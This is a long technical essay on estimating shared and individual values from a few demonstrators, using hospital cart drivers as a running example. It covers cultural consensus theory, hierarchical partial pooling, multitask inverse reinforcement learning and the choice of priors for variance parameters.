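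Two rounds of ratings are enough to separate the components but not to measure them well. In a second dataset, 19 people rated 66 faces ten times each. Shared and personal taste came out about equal when the analysis used all ten rounds. With only two rounds, the estimate of shared taste ranged from 39% to 62% of the two combined, depending on which rounds were used. The estimates stabilized after about six rounds.

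Simulations with 20 to 100 raters and 10 to 60 items led to the advice to use at least 60 raters and 30 items. Gains in precision levelled off around those numbers. Too few items did particular harm: for within-rater reliability, 100 raters with ten items did no better than 20 raters with 20 items. Extra items did most to sharpen the estimate of the shared component, while extra raters did most for the rater-by-item component. Five drivers are far short of 60, so even with plenty of runs to rate, a hospital would learn much more about what those five share than about how tastes vary among its staff. (If it could assume that everyone shares the same values, far fewer people would do.)

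The proportions also depend on what the raters see and how they answer. The same objects that divided people on beauty produced very high agreement on how dangerous they looked. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) found that shared variance exceeded personal variance for simple judgments such as masculinity, and the reverse for complex ones such as trustworthiness. Using a more varied set of faces and replacing a multi-point scale with a yes-or-no answer each increased the shared part. Drivers will agree almost perfectly when they compare a smooth run with one that hits a parked bed, but they may agree on nothing when every run is smooth and the runs differ only by 20 centimetres in their distance from the wall.

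## How many demonstrators are enough

Sixty raters may be the right number for measuring how much tastes vary, but a hospital with five drivers may only want to know whether its cart can infer that people stop at a crossing because all five did. Five drivers are either far too few or nearly enough for that, depending on what the hospital is willing to assume.

### What unanimity shows on its own

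Suppose the hospital picked its drivers at random from a large staff, and let q be the share of the staff who would not have stopped. The chance that n drivers all stop is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were large, unanimity would be a surprising coincidence, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which the chance of that coincidence falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Drivers, all of whom stop | Upper bound on the share of staff who would not |
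|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger samples the bound is close to 3/n. With three drivers, the data can't rule out that most of the staff go straight through. These bounds are worst cases, so a best guess would be lower. Someone who started out thinking every value of q was equally likely would expect, after five stops, that about one person in seven does not stop. That estimate depends on a starting assumption about the staff, which the bound does not require.

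The estimate for hugging the wall is even less precise. One of the five drivers does it, so the 95% interval for the share of staff who do is 0.5% to 72%. The habit could be limited to one porter in 200, or most porters could share it, in which case the other four drivers are the exceptions.

The same number of drivers gives a tighter bound when the staff is small. If only twelve people ever move carts, and five chosen at random all stop, then at most four of the other seven don't, at the same level of confidence. None of these figures apply if the five are volunteers or all come from one shift.

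### The cultural consensus model

Anthropologists often have to learn about a community from a few people, whom they call informants. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) sets out a model that justifies this under stated conditions. The researcher asks every informant the same questions without knowing the correct answers or which informants are reliable. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the task to working out the answer key of a test while grading the people who took it.

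The model makes three assumptions. A single answer key applies to everybody. Informants answer independently of one another, so that they agree only because each of them has some grasp of the key. And each informant has a fixed competence D, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any question on the list. An informant who doesn't know picks one of the L possible answers at random, so the probability of a correct answer is

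D + (1 − D)/L.

With two possible answers and a competence of 0.7, this is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85.

Nobody can observe competence directly, because nobody has the key, but it leaves a trace in how often informants match. With probability DᵢDⱼ, informants i and j both know the answer and are certain to match. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer with probability 1/L. So

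P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

Solving for the product gives the match rate corrected for guessing:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × match rate − 1)/(L − 1).

For true-or-false questions, the score is twice the match rate minus one. Two people who match half the time score zero, because coin tosses would match equally often.

One pair of informants yields one equation with two unknowns. Three informants yield three equations with three unknowns, and then the competences come out:

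D₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃),

where m₁₂ is the corrected match rate of informants 1 and 2, and so on. In a test that Romney and colleagues ran on students, three of them matched one another on 27, 25 and 34 of 40 true-or-false questions. The corrected rates are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, and the formula gives competences of 0.35, 0.99 and 0.71. The students' actual marks, also corrected for guessing, were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. The calculation never used the right answers.

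With more informants, there are more pairs than unknowns, and because of sampling error no list of competences fits every pair exactly. Romney and colleagues use a form of factor analysis to find the list whose pairwise products come closest to the corrected match rates. They call this a single-factor solution because one number per person must account for all the agreement.

The last step uses Bayes' theorem to recover the key. Before anyone answers, "true" and "false" are equally likely. Each informant's answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 + D)/(1 − D), the ratio of right to wrong answers on two-option questions for a person of competence D. At a competence of 0.7, the ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If three such people agree, the odds are (0.85/0.15)³, about 182 to 1, which is a confidence of 99.5%. Better informants count for more, so one person with a competence of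 0.9, whose ratio is 19, outweighs two people with 0.5, whose ratios of 3 multiply to 9.

### Why three people can mean 63% or 99.5%

The two figures apply to different problems. The sampling bound is for estimating a share of people, which could be anywhere from none to all, and each driver shows only what one member of staff does. The consensus model assumes that the hospital has one answer, to stop or not to stop, and that each of the three drivers gives fallible evidence of it. Some staff would still get it wrong (15% of them on any question, at a competence of 0.7), but only because they guessed. In the notation of shared and personal parts, the model sets every quirk to zero before any data are collected and attributes all disagreement to ignorance.

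The 99.5% is therefore only as reliable as the assumption. In a hospital where 60% of staff firmly believed that carts should stop and 40% believed just as firmly that they should roll through slowly, three randomly chosen drivers would be unanimous 28% of the time. An analyst who assumed a competence of 0.7 would report 99.5% confidence each time, but in 23% of those cases all three drivers would hold the minority view.

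The same arithmetic applies to the driver who hugs the wall. Four drivers keep off the wall and one doesn't, which is a net lead of three, so the model again assigns 99.5% probability to keeping off the wall being the hospital's answer. It treats the fifth driver as someone who didn't know the answer and guessed wrong.

The competence of 0.7 also has to be estimated, and a crossing and a wall provide too few questions to do that. Match rates are unreliable without many questions, and *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that consensus models cannot be applied to a single question. Even with 40 true-or-false questions, the standard error of a corrected match rate can reach 0.16. The hospital would need to watch how its drivers handle dozens of questions, such as who gives way at the lifts, where empty carts are left and which doors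 are for patients only.

### Four students, 37 answers out of 40

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences calculated only from how often students' answers matched each other correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' marks, and the reconstructed answer key was right on all but one question. It got that one wrong because most of the students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, and the method cannot correct a mistake that most people share.

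Then they kept only four students, two strong and two weak, and the method still got 37 of the 40 questions right. On thirty questions at least three of the four agreed, and the majority was right every time. The students split evenly on the other ten, and the competence weights broke seven of those ties correctly, where coin tosses would have averaged five. A plain majority vote with ties broken at random would therefore have scored about 35, so most of the success came from asking questions with right answers that people tend to know. The method assigned 98% confidence to one of its three wrong answers.

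The paper turns the model into a table of sample sizes, and its standard example is nine informants with a competence of 0.7. That many will correctly settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions at a confidence of 0.99 or better. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A confidence of 0.99 requires odds of 99 to 1. A lead of two votes gives only 32 to 1 and a lead of three gives 182 to 1, so the right answer has to win by at least six votes to three. With nine informants who are each right 85% of the time, it does so on 97% of questions. The same standard at other levels of competence requires the following:

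| Average competence | Lead needed | Informants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 |

Five informants with a competence of 0.7 would settle about 84% of questions, so five drivers are nearly enough. The table stops at 0.5 because the authors doubt that the model applies to groups that agree less than that.

### Checking for a single answer key

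All of this assumes a common key, and the data can cast doubt on that assumption. If the assumptions hold, the corrected match rate of any two people is the product of their competences. In the factor analysis, the first factor (the pattern that accounts for the most agreement) should then be several times as large as the second, and everybody's score on it should be positive. Researchers commonly ask for a ratio above three. The students' general knowledge data met this threshold, with a first factor of 13.95 and a second of 2.71.

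Romney and colleagues applied the check to Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town. Weller had asked 24 women which of 27 diseases were contagious and which needed "hot" or "cold" medicines. Many anthropologists thought people across Latin America shared a belief in this hot-cold distinction.

| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by first factor | 69% | 23% |
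| Variance explained by second factor | 8% | 20% |
| People with a negative score | none | 11 of 23 |
| Average correlation between two people | 0.69 | 0.13 |

On contagion, the women had an average competence of 0.82, and the model classified every disease with a confidence above 0.9999. On hot and cold medicines, their answers failed both parts of the check. Keeping only the 12 women with positive scores didn't help, since the two largest factors were again about equal. Romney and colleagues concluded that the women had no coherent set of shared beliefs about which diseases need which medicine. A group large enough to establish a common answer on one topic can therefore fail to provide one on another.

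Both halves of the check are necessary. In *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, Mueller and Veinott (2008) ran it on 19 US Senate votes that a trade union federation had singled out as important. The first factor explained 92% of the variance and was 25 times the size of the second, but more than half of the senators had negative scores on it. The factor's size alone would have wrongly suggested overwhelming consensus. When two camps give opposite answers to the same questions, one large factor describes both, with positive scores for one camp and negative scores for the other.

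The check is also weak in small groups. With three informants, the three match rates generally determine the three competences exactly, leaving no data to test the model. Five informants are better, since they give ten match rates for five unknowns. But the check still pools all the questions. A driver who departs from the others on one question in 40 loses one match in 40 with each of them, which lowers the corrected rates by 0.05, well within the standard error. Romney and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the answer to any particular question. Hugging the wall is this kind of departure, so the hospital could easily pass the check without learning anything about it.

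If a hospital has too few drivers, simulating more may not help. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had language models play four people from each of 20 countries and answer moral dilemmas, then checked whether each panel had a ratio above three. Every panel passed, with median ratios of 22 and 23 for the two models tested. However, the four personas on a panel came from a single language model, and any two gave the same answer about 95% of the time, so their agreement can't substitute for agreement among four residents.

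In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared simulated informants with real ones. They put World Values Survey questions to ten language models, with six prompts each, and ran a consensus analysis on the models' answers and on those of people in ten countries. On corruption, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on 80% of questions in ethnically diverse countries and 88% in more homogeneous ones. But the models agreed with each other too much. Their first factor explained more of the variance than the human one did, by 23 percentage points in the diverse countries and 12 in the homogeneous ones. On happiness in the homogeneous countries, it explained 31 points less. If simulated staff overstate agreement as the models did on corruption, adding them would raise the estimated competence and make too few informants seem sufficient. Real informants can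 mislead in a similar way if they never disagree. Pothugunta and Lalor note that differences in competence can't be estimated from perfectly uniform answers. For five drivers who match on everything, the formulas above put all five competences at 1 and the confidence in every answer at 100%.

### Knowledge, preferences and agreement

Romney and colleagues say that the questions must concern a shared system of beliefs, not idiosyncratic preferences, so the table does not show that nine people are enough to learn what a hospital values. The model breaks down when informants have "negative" competence, meaning they "know" an answer that differs from the key. Romney and colleagues think this is probably a good feature, since a culture in which everyone had a private view of everything would not be coherent. They leave "preference" data to other models.

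The hospital can partly avoid this problem by changing what it asks. A few well-informed drivers may be enough to answer "Does a cart have to stop at this crossing?", because the question is about the hospital, and drivers can know the answer even if they wish it were different. But drivers can answer only for themselves when asked "Which of these two runs do you like better?" Bicchieri's normative expectations are closer to the first kind of question, while a demonstration mixes information about the hospital with the driver's own preferences.

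Even a real consensus shows only what a group believes, and the group may be wrong. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments* says the models assume that the consensus answer is correct, which is reasonable if "correct" means what the group believes. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* found general agreement among lay women and traditional birth attendants about the signs, causes and treatment of bleeding after childbirth, with a factor ratio of 5.9 and an average competence of 0.59. The study aimed to find beliefs that might lead women to seek help too late.

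*Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger, 1999) makes a more fundamental criticism. Aunger had interviewed 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest of central Africa about the foods they avoid, and ran the standard analysis on many different subsets of them. The consensus answers from random samples of different sizes within one ethnic group varied almost as much as those from different ethnic groups. A person's competence score also depended on who else was in the sample. Aunger could fairly easily assemble a subset that failed the check, although all the other analyses indicated a consensus.

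Aunger admits that some of these manipulations, such as leaving out the youngest informants or recoding the answers, depart from normal practice, and the article summarises the results without giving figures. The random samples are harder to dismiss, because anyone relying on the sample-size table would also draw some people at random from one group. According to the table, the answers should hardly depend on who is drawn.

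Aunger also argues that agreement is a poor sign that people have learned something from one another. In a study by Boster and Weller, Americans classified foods as "hot" or "cold" about as consistently as people whose culture has an explicit system for doing so. The Americans, who have no such system, apparently went by how spicy a food is and how warm it usually is when served. People can also disagree about beliefs they learned from one another. Beliefs about hot and cold remedies go back to Hippocrates, so people must have passed them on, yet several studies found too little agreement to count as consensus.

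This objection matters more to an anthropologist than to the designer of a cart. If all the drivers slow down on a wet floor, the cart should too, whether the drivers were taught to or each worked it out alone. The objection does matter to a designer who also needs to know whether slowing down is a norm. Aunger proposes reporting how beliefs are distributed among a group's members instead of looking for one true description of the group.

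### More than one answer key

Later versions of the model drop its main assumption, that everyone shares one answer key. Mueller and Veinott allow several keys. Their algorithm assigns people at random to a fixed number of groups, finds the most likely key for each group, moves each person to the group whose key best fits their answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They run it with one group, two groups and so on, and choose the number that fits best after a penalty for the extra answers that each new group needs. For the Senate, they found four groups, two almost entirely Democratic and two entirely Republican, although the algorithm had no information about party.

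They also reanalyzed the Guatemalan interviews. The women again formed a single group on contagion. They had seemed to share no belief about hot and cold medicines, but now they formed two groups that appeared to hold opposed beliefs. The groups largely agreed about 13 of the diseases and disagreed about the other 14. Among those 14, one group tended to assign hot treatments to contagious diseases (a correlation of 0.79), while the other tended to do the opposite (−0.85).

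The two correlations together are weaker evidence than they seem, because Mueller and Veinott selected diseases on which the groups disagree, so if one group's answers rise with contagion, the other's will tend to fall. But the algorithm formed the groups without using the answers about contagion, so it did not create the link with contagion. With 23 or 24 women, the finding still needs to be checked in a second sample, which could also test whether the groups differ in age and number of children, as they seemed to here.

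The mathematics behind the check extends to this case. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, proved that under their model the correlation between two people's answers is a product of three correlations:

- between the first person's answers and that person's own key
- between the second person's answers and that person's own key
- between the two keys.

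If everybody has the same key, the last of these is 1 and one factor is enough. If there are several keys, more than one substantial factor should appear. The software fits the model with a chosen number of cultures, simulates new data from the result, and compares the simulated factors with the real ones. This is a better test than a ratio of three, but it needs more people. A simulation illustrating the pattern for three cultures used 45 informants, 15 per culture, answering 30 questions.

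Their model accepts answers on a continuous scale, so the hospital could use distances from the wall in metres. It also gives each person two response biases, one for spreading answers out or bunching them together and one for shifting them all in the same direction. If a driver kept half a metre further left than everyone else in every corridor, the model would attribute the difference to the second bias. This would improve the estimate of the shared answer, but it would treat what may be a preference as a habit of using the scale.

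Assigning each person to one culture is a simplification. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues note in *When there is more than one answer key* that people pick up cultural knowledge from personal experience, informal learning and schooling, and they ask how far each individual draws on each source. For example, a night porter who trained as a nurse may follow the porters' norms at the crossing and the nurses' norms at the ward door.

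Five drivers are too few for any of this. If only one of them is a night porter, there is no second night porter to give matching answers that could reveal a night-shift key. A driver who disagrees with the others only about the wall can't reasonably be said to belong to a different culture. Describing that driver requires a model in which each person can differ from the group on one feature while sharing the rest.

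## Estimating the group's values and each person's departure together

Partial pooling estimates each person's values from their own data and the group's data together. It falls between two simpler methods. Complete pooling fits one set of weights to everybody's runs, so the cart would treat the wall-hugger as an average driver. Separate fits give each driver their own weights, but the other four drivers' runs don't help estimate the fifth driver's weights.

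### How far to pull an estimate towards the group

The model starts from the split used earlier, wᵢ = μ + δᵢ, and adds two bell curves, one for quirks and one for momentary noise:

δᵢ ~ Normal(0, B)

own estimateᵢ ~ Normal(wᵢ, S/n).

B is the between-person variance, which measures how much people's lasting weights differ. S is the sampling variance of one demonstration, which measures how widely estimates from single runs by the same driver would scatter. Averaging n runs reduces this variance to S/n. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, because people vary around the group and runs vary around the person.

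If we know μ, B and S, the best estimate of a person's weight is

μ + k × (own estimate − μ), where k = B / (B + S/n).

The number k is the fraction of the apparent departure that the estimate keeps. Pulling the rest back towards the group is called shrinkage.

Suppose the staff put an average weight of 2 on staying close to the left wall, with B = 0.25 and S = 1, and one driver's first run suggests a weight of 5. Then k = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the driver's estimated weight is 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, since most of the difference from the group average appears to be noise. If sixteen of the driver's runs also average 5, the sampling variance falls to 1/16, k rises to 0.8, and the estimate becomes 4.4, since most of the difference now appears to reflect the driver's own values.

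The average squared error of each method, over many drivers, is as follows.

| Runs per driver | One estimate for everybody | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Partial pooling helps most at four runs, where complete pooling and separate fits have equal error and partial pooling halves it. With very little data, its results are close to those of complete pooling, and with a lot of data they are close to those of separate fits.

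In practice the hospital has to estimate μ and B from the same drivers. The drivers' individual estimates vary because of both quirks and noise, so subtracting S/n from the variance of those estimates gives a rough value for B. The group mean is an average of the individual estimates, with each driver weighted in proportion to 1/(B + S/n). In the example, a driver with sixteen runs gets four times the weight of a driver with one run, and no driver can get more than five times that weight. Pooling the runs would instead give the driver with sixteen runs sixteen times the weight.

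B can also differ between features. With a single driver, someone had to decide in advance that stopping at crossings is mostly shared and distance from walls is mostly personal. With enough drivers, the model can learn this from the data, estimating B as near zero for crossings and large for walls. It then treats one odd run through a crossing as noise, but attributes much of an odd distance from the wall to the driver.

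### What it gained with 1,394 raters

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied the shrinkage formula to 1,394 people from PRISM who had rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. One reward model scored every reply. For each person, Raj fitted a straight line predicting their ratings from the model's scores, then shrank the line's slope and height towards the group's. On ratings held back for testing, the typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with the shrunken lines (partial pooling).

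Partial pooling made a bigger difference for people with few ratings. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single group line, while partial pooling beat it with five or more. With about three ratings, partial pooling did worse than the group line. On average, it could not do worse if the variances and the bell-curve assumptions were all correct, so at least one of them must be wrong when people have given so few ratings.

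Most of the gain came from accounting for how people use the scale. Shrinking only the height of each line cut the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for shrinking both height and slope. A line that slopes upwards doesn't change the order of the replies, so partial pooling and the group line both predicted which of two replies a person preferred 68% of the time. The reward model itself has to vary from user to user to capture people who would rank the replies differently.

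### Several demonstrators, several rewards

In IRL, nobody observes a driver's weights directly, so the model needs another layer between weights and actions. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) adds this layer. The paper uses the term "tasks", but the same mathematics applies whether one expert does several tasks or several experts do the same task with different preferences.

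In their first model, each demonstrator's reward function comes from an unknown population distribution, which has its own prior. The demonstrator then picks actions with probability proportional to exp(c × Q), where Q is the best total future reward available after that action and c measures how consistently the person takes the best action. Doubling every reward would have the same effect on behaviour as doubling c. To separate the scale of the rewards from c, the model gives every reward function a fixed total of 1, divided among the possible situations. The division then represents a driver's values, and c describes how reliably the driver acts on them.

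The simplest way to fit this model is to make many random guesses and average them, giving more weight to those that better explain the recorded actions. For each guess, the algorithm draws a population distribution, then a reward function and a value of c for each demonstrator. It works out how such people would behave and weights the guess by how probable the recorded actions would be under it. The weighted averages are the estimates. This is slow because few random guesses fit every demonstrator at once, so Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also use a sampler that moves from one guess to the next.

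Their second model reverses the order by first inferring how each person tends to act, then finding the rewards for which that behaviour would be nearly optimal. The prior is now on how far people fall short of the best they could do, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find more natural to specify than a formula for choosing actions. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also infers behaviour before rewards, using demonstrations from several groups.

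They tested both models on simulated demonstrators. In a small task with a chain of states, the first model's advantage over imitating the demonstrators grew as the same ten demonstrations covered more reward functions. On single chain tasks with longer demonstrations, the second model did better than imitation, while the guessing version of the first converged slowly. Another experiment used randomly generated environments with up to 20 reward functions and one 50-step demonstration of each. As demonstrators were added, an earlier method that assumed one common reward got slowly worse because the demonstrators did not share one, while the hierarchical version improved because each new demonstrator added information about the population.

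The simulated rewards came from the kind of hierarchical distribution the model assumes, so this result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, not that real people's rewards are distributed that way. If people fall into sharply different types, for example, a pooled fit can produce an average reward that suits none of them well. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) describe this problem in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* and sort demonstrators into clusters instead.

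A more recent method shares information in another way. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe everyone's behaviour as a mixture of a few common patterns, with each person mixing them in different proportions. What one person does in a place can then help to estimate what another would want there. With 128 simulated people, they compared estimated and true rewards in places that a person had never visited but others had:

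| Simulated task | Correlation with shared patterns | Correlation with separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Finding a way through rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Choosing recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 |

This works only if the people who visit each place differ enough to reveal all the patterns there. If only one driver cares about the left wall, the other four cannot show what that preference would mean in a corridor the first driver has never used. Pooling therefore helps least with a quirk that nobody else has. The method also pulls each person's proportions towards zero rather than a group average, so it gives no direct estimate of the shared part. Tran and colleagues used only synthetic environments and leave tests on real behaviour for later.

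### Moral judgments from eight answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fitted a hierarchical model to real people's decisions on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each session has 13 dilemmas, involving 20 kinds of character such as an old man or a female doctor. The model builds on a theory of how people learn moral principles from one another, set out in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017).

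The model reduces the characters and their circumstances to 18 features, such as being young or being a doctor. Each respondent has a weight for every feature. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model using these scores. Each respondent's weights come from a bell curve centred on the group's weights, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm.

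Eight answers are too few to determine a respondent's 18 weights, so the model shrinks each weight towards the group's and estimates which weights vary together. If people who prioritize infants also tend to prioritize pregnant women, a respondent's answers about infants change the estimate for pregnancy too. In the hospital, if drivers who always stop at crossings also tend to slow down on wet floors, the model could use a driver's stops at crossings to predict that they will slow down on wet floors, before it has any data on them there.

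For the main test, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 decisions of 10,000 respondents, 130,000 in all. They drew groups of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. There were three benchmarks:

- one set of weights on the characters, shared by everybody
- one set of weights on the features, shared by everybody
- separate weights on the features for each respondent.

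The separate weights did not improve as the group grew, because each person's estimate used only their own answers. The shared weights did improve, and the hierarchical model improved consistently up to 128 people. Kim and colleagues think the hierarchical model did better than the shared weights because it accounts for individual differences, and better than the separate weights because it draws on the group. They plot the accuracies but don't give percentages.

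A second check used response times, which had played no part in fitting the model. The 1,727 American respondents answered faster when the model gave one option a high probability and slower when it put the probability near 50%. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in people's answers comes from close decisions rather than carelessness.

The term "group norm" is too strong for what the model estimates, though. In the prediction test, respondents came from the website at large, and the model treated each sample as one group. The norm is also an average of personal weights, and it leaves out what respondents expect of one another, which Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires.

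Later work supports parts of this approach. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), people chose how to split money with someone else and predicted how others would split it. A model in which the predictor places the other person on continuous scales, and adjusts that placement after every choice, matched people's predictions better than did over 15,000 models that sorted others into types. Participants also began with definite expectations, such as that self-interest would dominate, much as the hierarchical model begins with a group mean. This is evidence about how people infer values, which may differ from how values are distributed.

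*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) extends shrinkage to rankings in which a person may leave some options unranked against each other, as a porter might with two runs they can't compare. Its model pulls each person's ranking towards a central one.

Asking people about their values can also add information. *From Weights to Words* (2026) fitted a preference model for each of 450 people, based on their choices in moral dilemmas. In one version of the task, people saw inferences about their values in plain language and could confirm or remove each one. Asking a driver "Do you like to keep near the left wall?" might save the hospital fifteen more runs.

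### What five people show about the between-person variance

Shrinkage depends on B, and five drivers provide little information about B. Even if the hospital knew all five weights exactly, a 95% interval for B would run from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. For an estimate of 0.25, that is 0.09 to 2.1. Across that interval, the estimate of the driver's weight in the worked example would range from 2.2 to 4.0 after one run, and from 3.8 to 4.9 after sixteen. As a driver makes more runs, the estimate of that driver's weight depends less on B, but only more drivers can make the interval for B much narrower.

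The estimate of B can also collapse to zero. With one run from each of five drivers, and true values of B = 0.25 and S = 1, the subtraction described earlier gives zero or less 47% of the time. With sixteen runs each, this still happens 6% of the time. In these cases k is zero, and the model gives every driver the group mean even though their values differ. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes the same problem when scientists combine a few studies, and recommends a prior on the variance to prevent it.

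With five people, that prior has a lot of influence. The table below shows the results when the hospital knows five drivers' weights exactly and those weights have a sample variance of 0.25. The last column applies the median value of B to a sixth driver, who has driven once and seems to have a weight of 5 in a group with a mean of 2.

| Prior | Median B | 95% interval for B | Sixth driver's weight |
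|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the logarithm of the standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.09 to 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Flat on the standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.11 to 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Flat on the variance | 0.72 | 0.14 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on the variance | 0.56 | 0.21 to 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Half-Cauchy on the standard deviation, scale 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.09 to 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Half-normal on the standard deviation, scale 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.09 to 1.0 | 2.6 |

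The three flat priors give quite different answers, though all of them sound neutral. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains the problem with each. The first fails altogether once the weights are uncertain, because it puts unlimited probability near a variance of zero, which noisy data can never rule out. A flat prior on the standard deviation needs at least three people, and with only four or five, Gelman worries that it will overestimate the spread and shrink too little. A flat prior on the variance needs at least four people and overestimates the spread more.

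The inverse-gamma distribution was long popular because it makes the computation easy, but its effect depends on the units. Here, inverse-gamma(1, 1) pushes B up, because 1 is large compared with 0.25. Gelman's example looks at the effects of coaching for a school test in eight schools. There, the same prior pulled the spread between schools down, because the effects were measured in test points and a plausible spread was up to about 20. Choosing parameters close to zero doesn't help, since the answer then depends on how close they are.

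Gelman recommends the half-t family for small groups and uses its best-known member, the half-Cauchy, which is highest at zero and falls slowly. With a scale of 0.5, this prior gives even odds that the standard deviation is below 0.5 and a 16% chance that it is above 2. Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, also prefer it to the inverse-gamma, particularly when most departures are close to zero and a few are large, as with one wall-hugger among five drivers. In a simulation study, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

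The half-normal falls much faster, making large values of B nearly impossible. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) recommends it for designs with at least 100 sites, where the data determine the variance well and the lighter tail makes the computation more stable. With five drivers, the scale matters more. The last two rows of the table look good partly because the scale of 0.5 equals the drivers' actual standard deviation. A half-normal with a scale of 0.1 would bring the median B down to about 0.09 and the sixth driver's weight to 2.2.

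Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine clinical trials. In *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), replacing a very wide half-normal prior with a narrow one shortened the interval for the overall effect by 18.4% with nine cancer trials, but by only 5.4% with 54 trials of a diabetes drug. The choice of prior can also change a conclusion. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) examined whether a heart treatment worked differently in women and men. The interval excluded "no difference" under every prior when all six studies were included, but only under the narrowest priors when the analysis was limited to the four largest and most recent.

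The best prior would come from similar cases. *The Quantification of Replicability* estimates how much effects typically vary across many comparable relationships in the genome and uses that estimate for a relationship with few studies. If other hospitals have recorded driving habits, a hospital could do the same with their records. Otherwise, it should fit the model with at least two reasonable priors and check whether the cart would behave differently.

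### When one driver moves the group

Suppose the five drivers' weights on staying near the left wall are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 6.0. Their median is 1.0, but the fifth driver's quirk raises their mean to 2.0, which is higher than the other four weights. A cart that used the mean as the shared weight would keep closer to the wall than most of the staff would like.

The outlier also distorts B. The variance of the first four weights is about 0.03, and adding the fifth raises it to 5.0. A sixth driver then makes one run, with a sampling variance of 1, and seems to have a weight of 3. If the group were only the first four, the model would shrink this to 1.05, treating the excess as noise. With the fifth driver included, it estimates 2.8. The larger variance makes the model attribute much more of a driver's apparent departure to a real quirk, even when the departure is noise.

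A bell curve causes this problem because it gives large departures almost no probability. The model can accommodate a 6.0 only by moving the mean or widening the whole curve, and it does both. The usual remedy is to use a heavy-tailed distribution for the quirks, such as Student's t, which is shaped much like a bell curve in the middle but falls far more slowly at the edges. The model can then place most people close together and one person far away.

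When the t distribution has ν degrees of freedom and scale s, the estimate of the group value is again a weighted average, in which each person's weight is

(ν + 1) / (ν + d²/s²),

where d is the person's distance from the group value. A person close to the group has a weight just above 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the distance grows. With four degrees of freedom and s estimated from the same five drivers, the group value comes out at about 1.1 instead of 2.0.

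Heavy tails also reduce how far the group pulls an outlier's estimate toward its mean. In the first worked example, sixteen runs averaged 5, the group mean was 2 and the estimate was 4.4. Under that model, a gap this large would occur about once in twelve million drivers, yet the formula still shrinks it by a fifth. If quirks instead follow a t distribution with the same scale and four degrees of freedom, the estimate is about 4.9. The half-Cauchy prior on the standard deviation also has a heavy tail, but it allows the whole group to be widely spread, while t-distributed quirks allow one person to be far from an otherwise closely clustered group.

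Five people are too few to show how heavy the tails should be, so that too is partly a guess. The estimate of 1.1 describes a typical driver well, but the mean of 2.0 is the right figure for a hospital that wants to maximise the staff's average reward, because it takes into account how strongly the fifth driver cares. The 6.0 may also be the only sign of a large minority, since a sample of five can't even rule out that most of the staff hug the wall.

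### People whom shrinkage makes worse off

Partial pooling lowers the average error, but it doesn't lower everyone's. It improves on a person's own estimate only if the person's true departure from the group satisfies

δ² < 2B + S/n.

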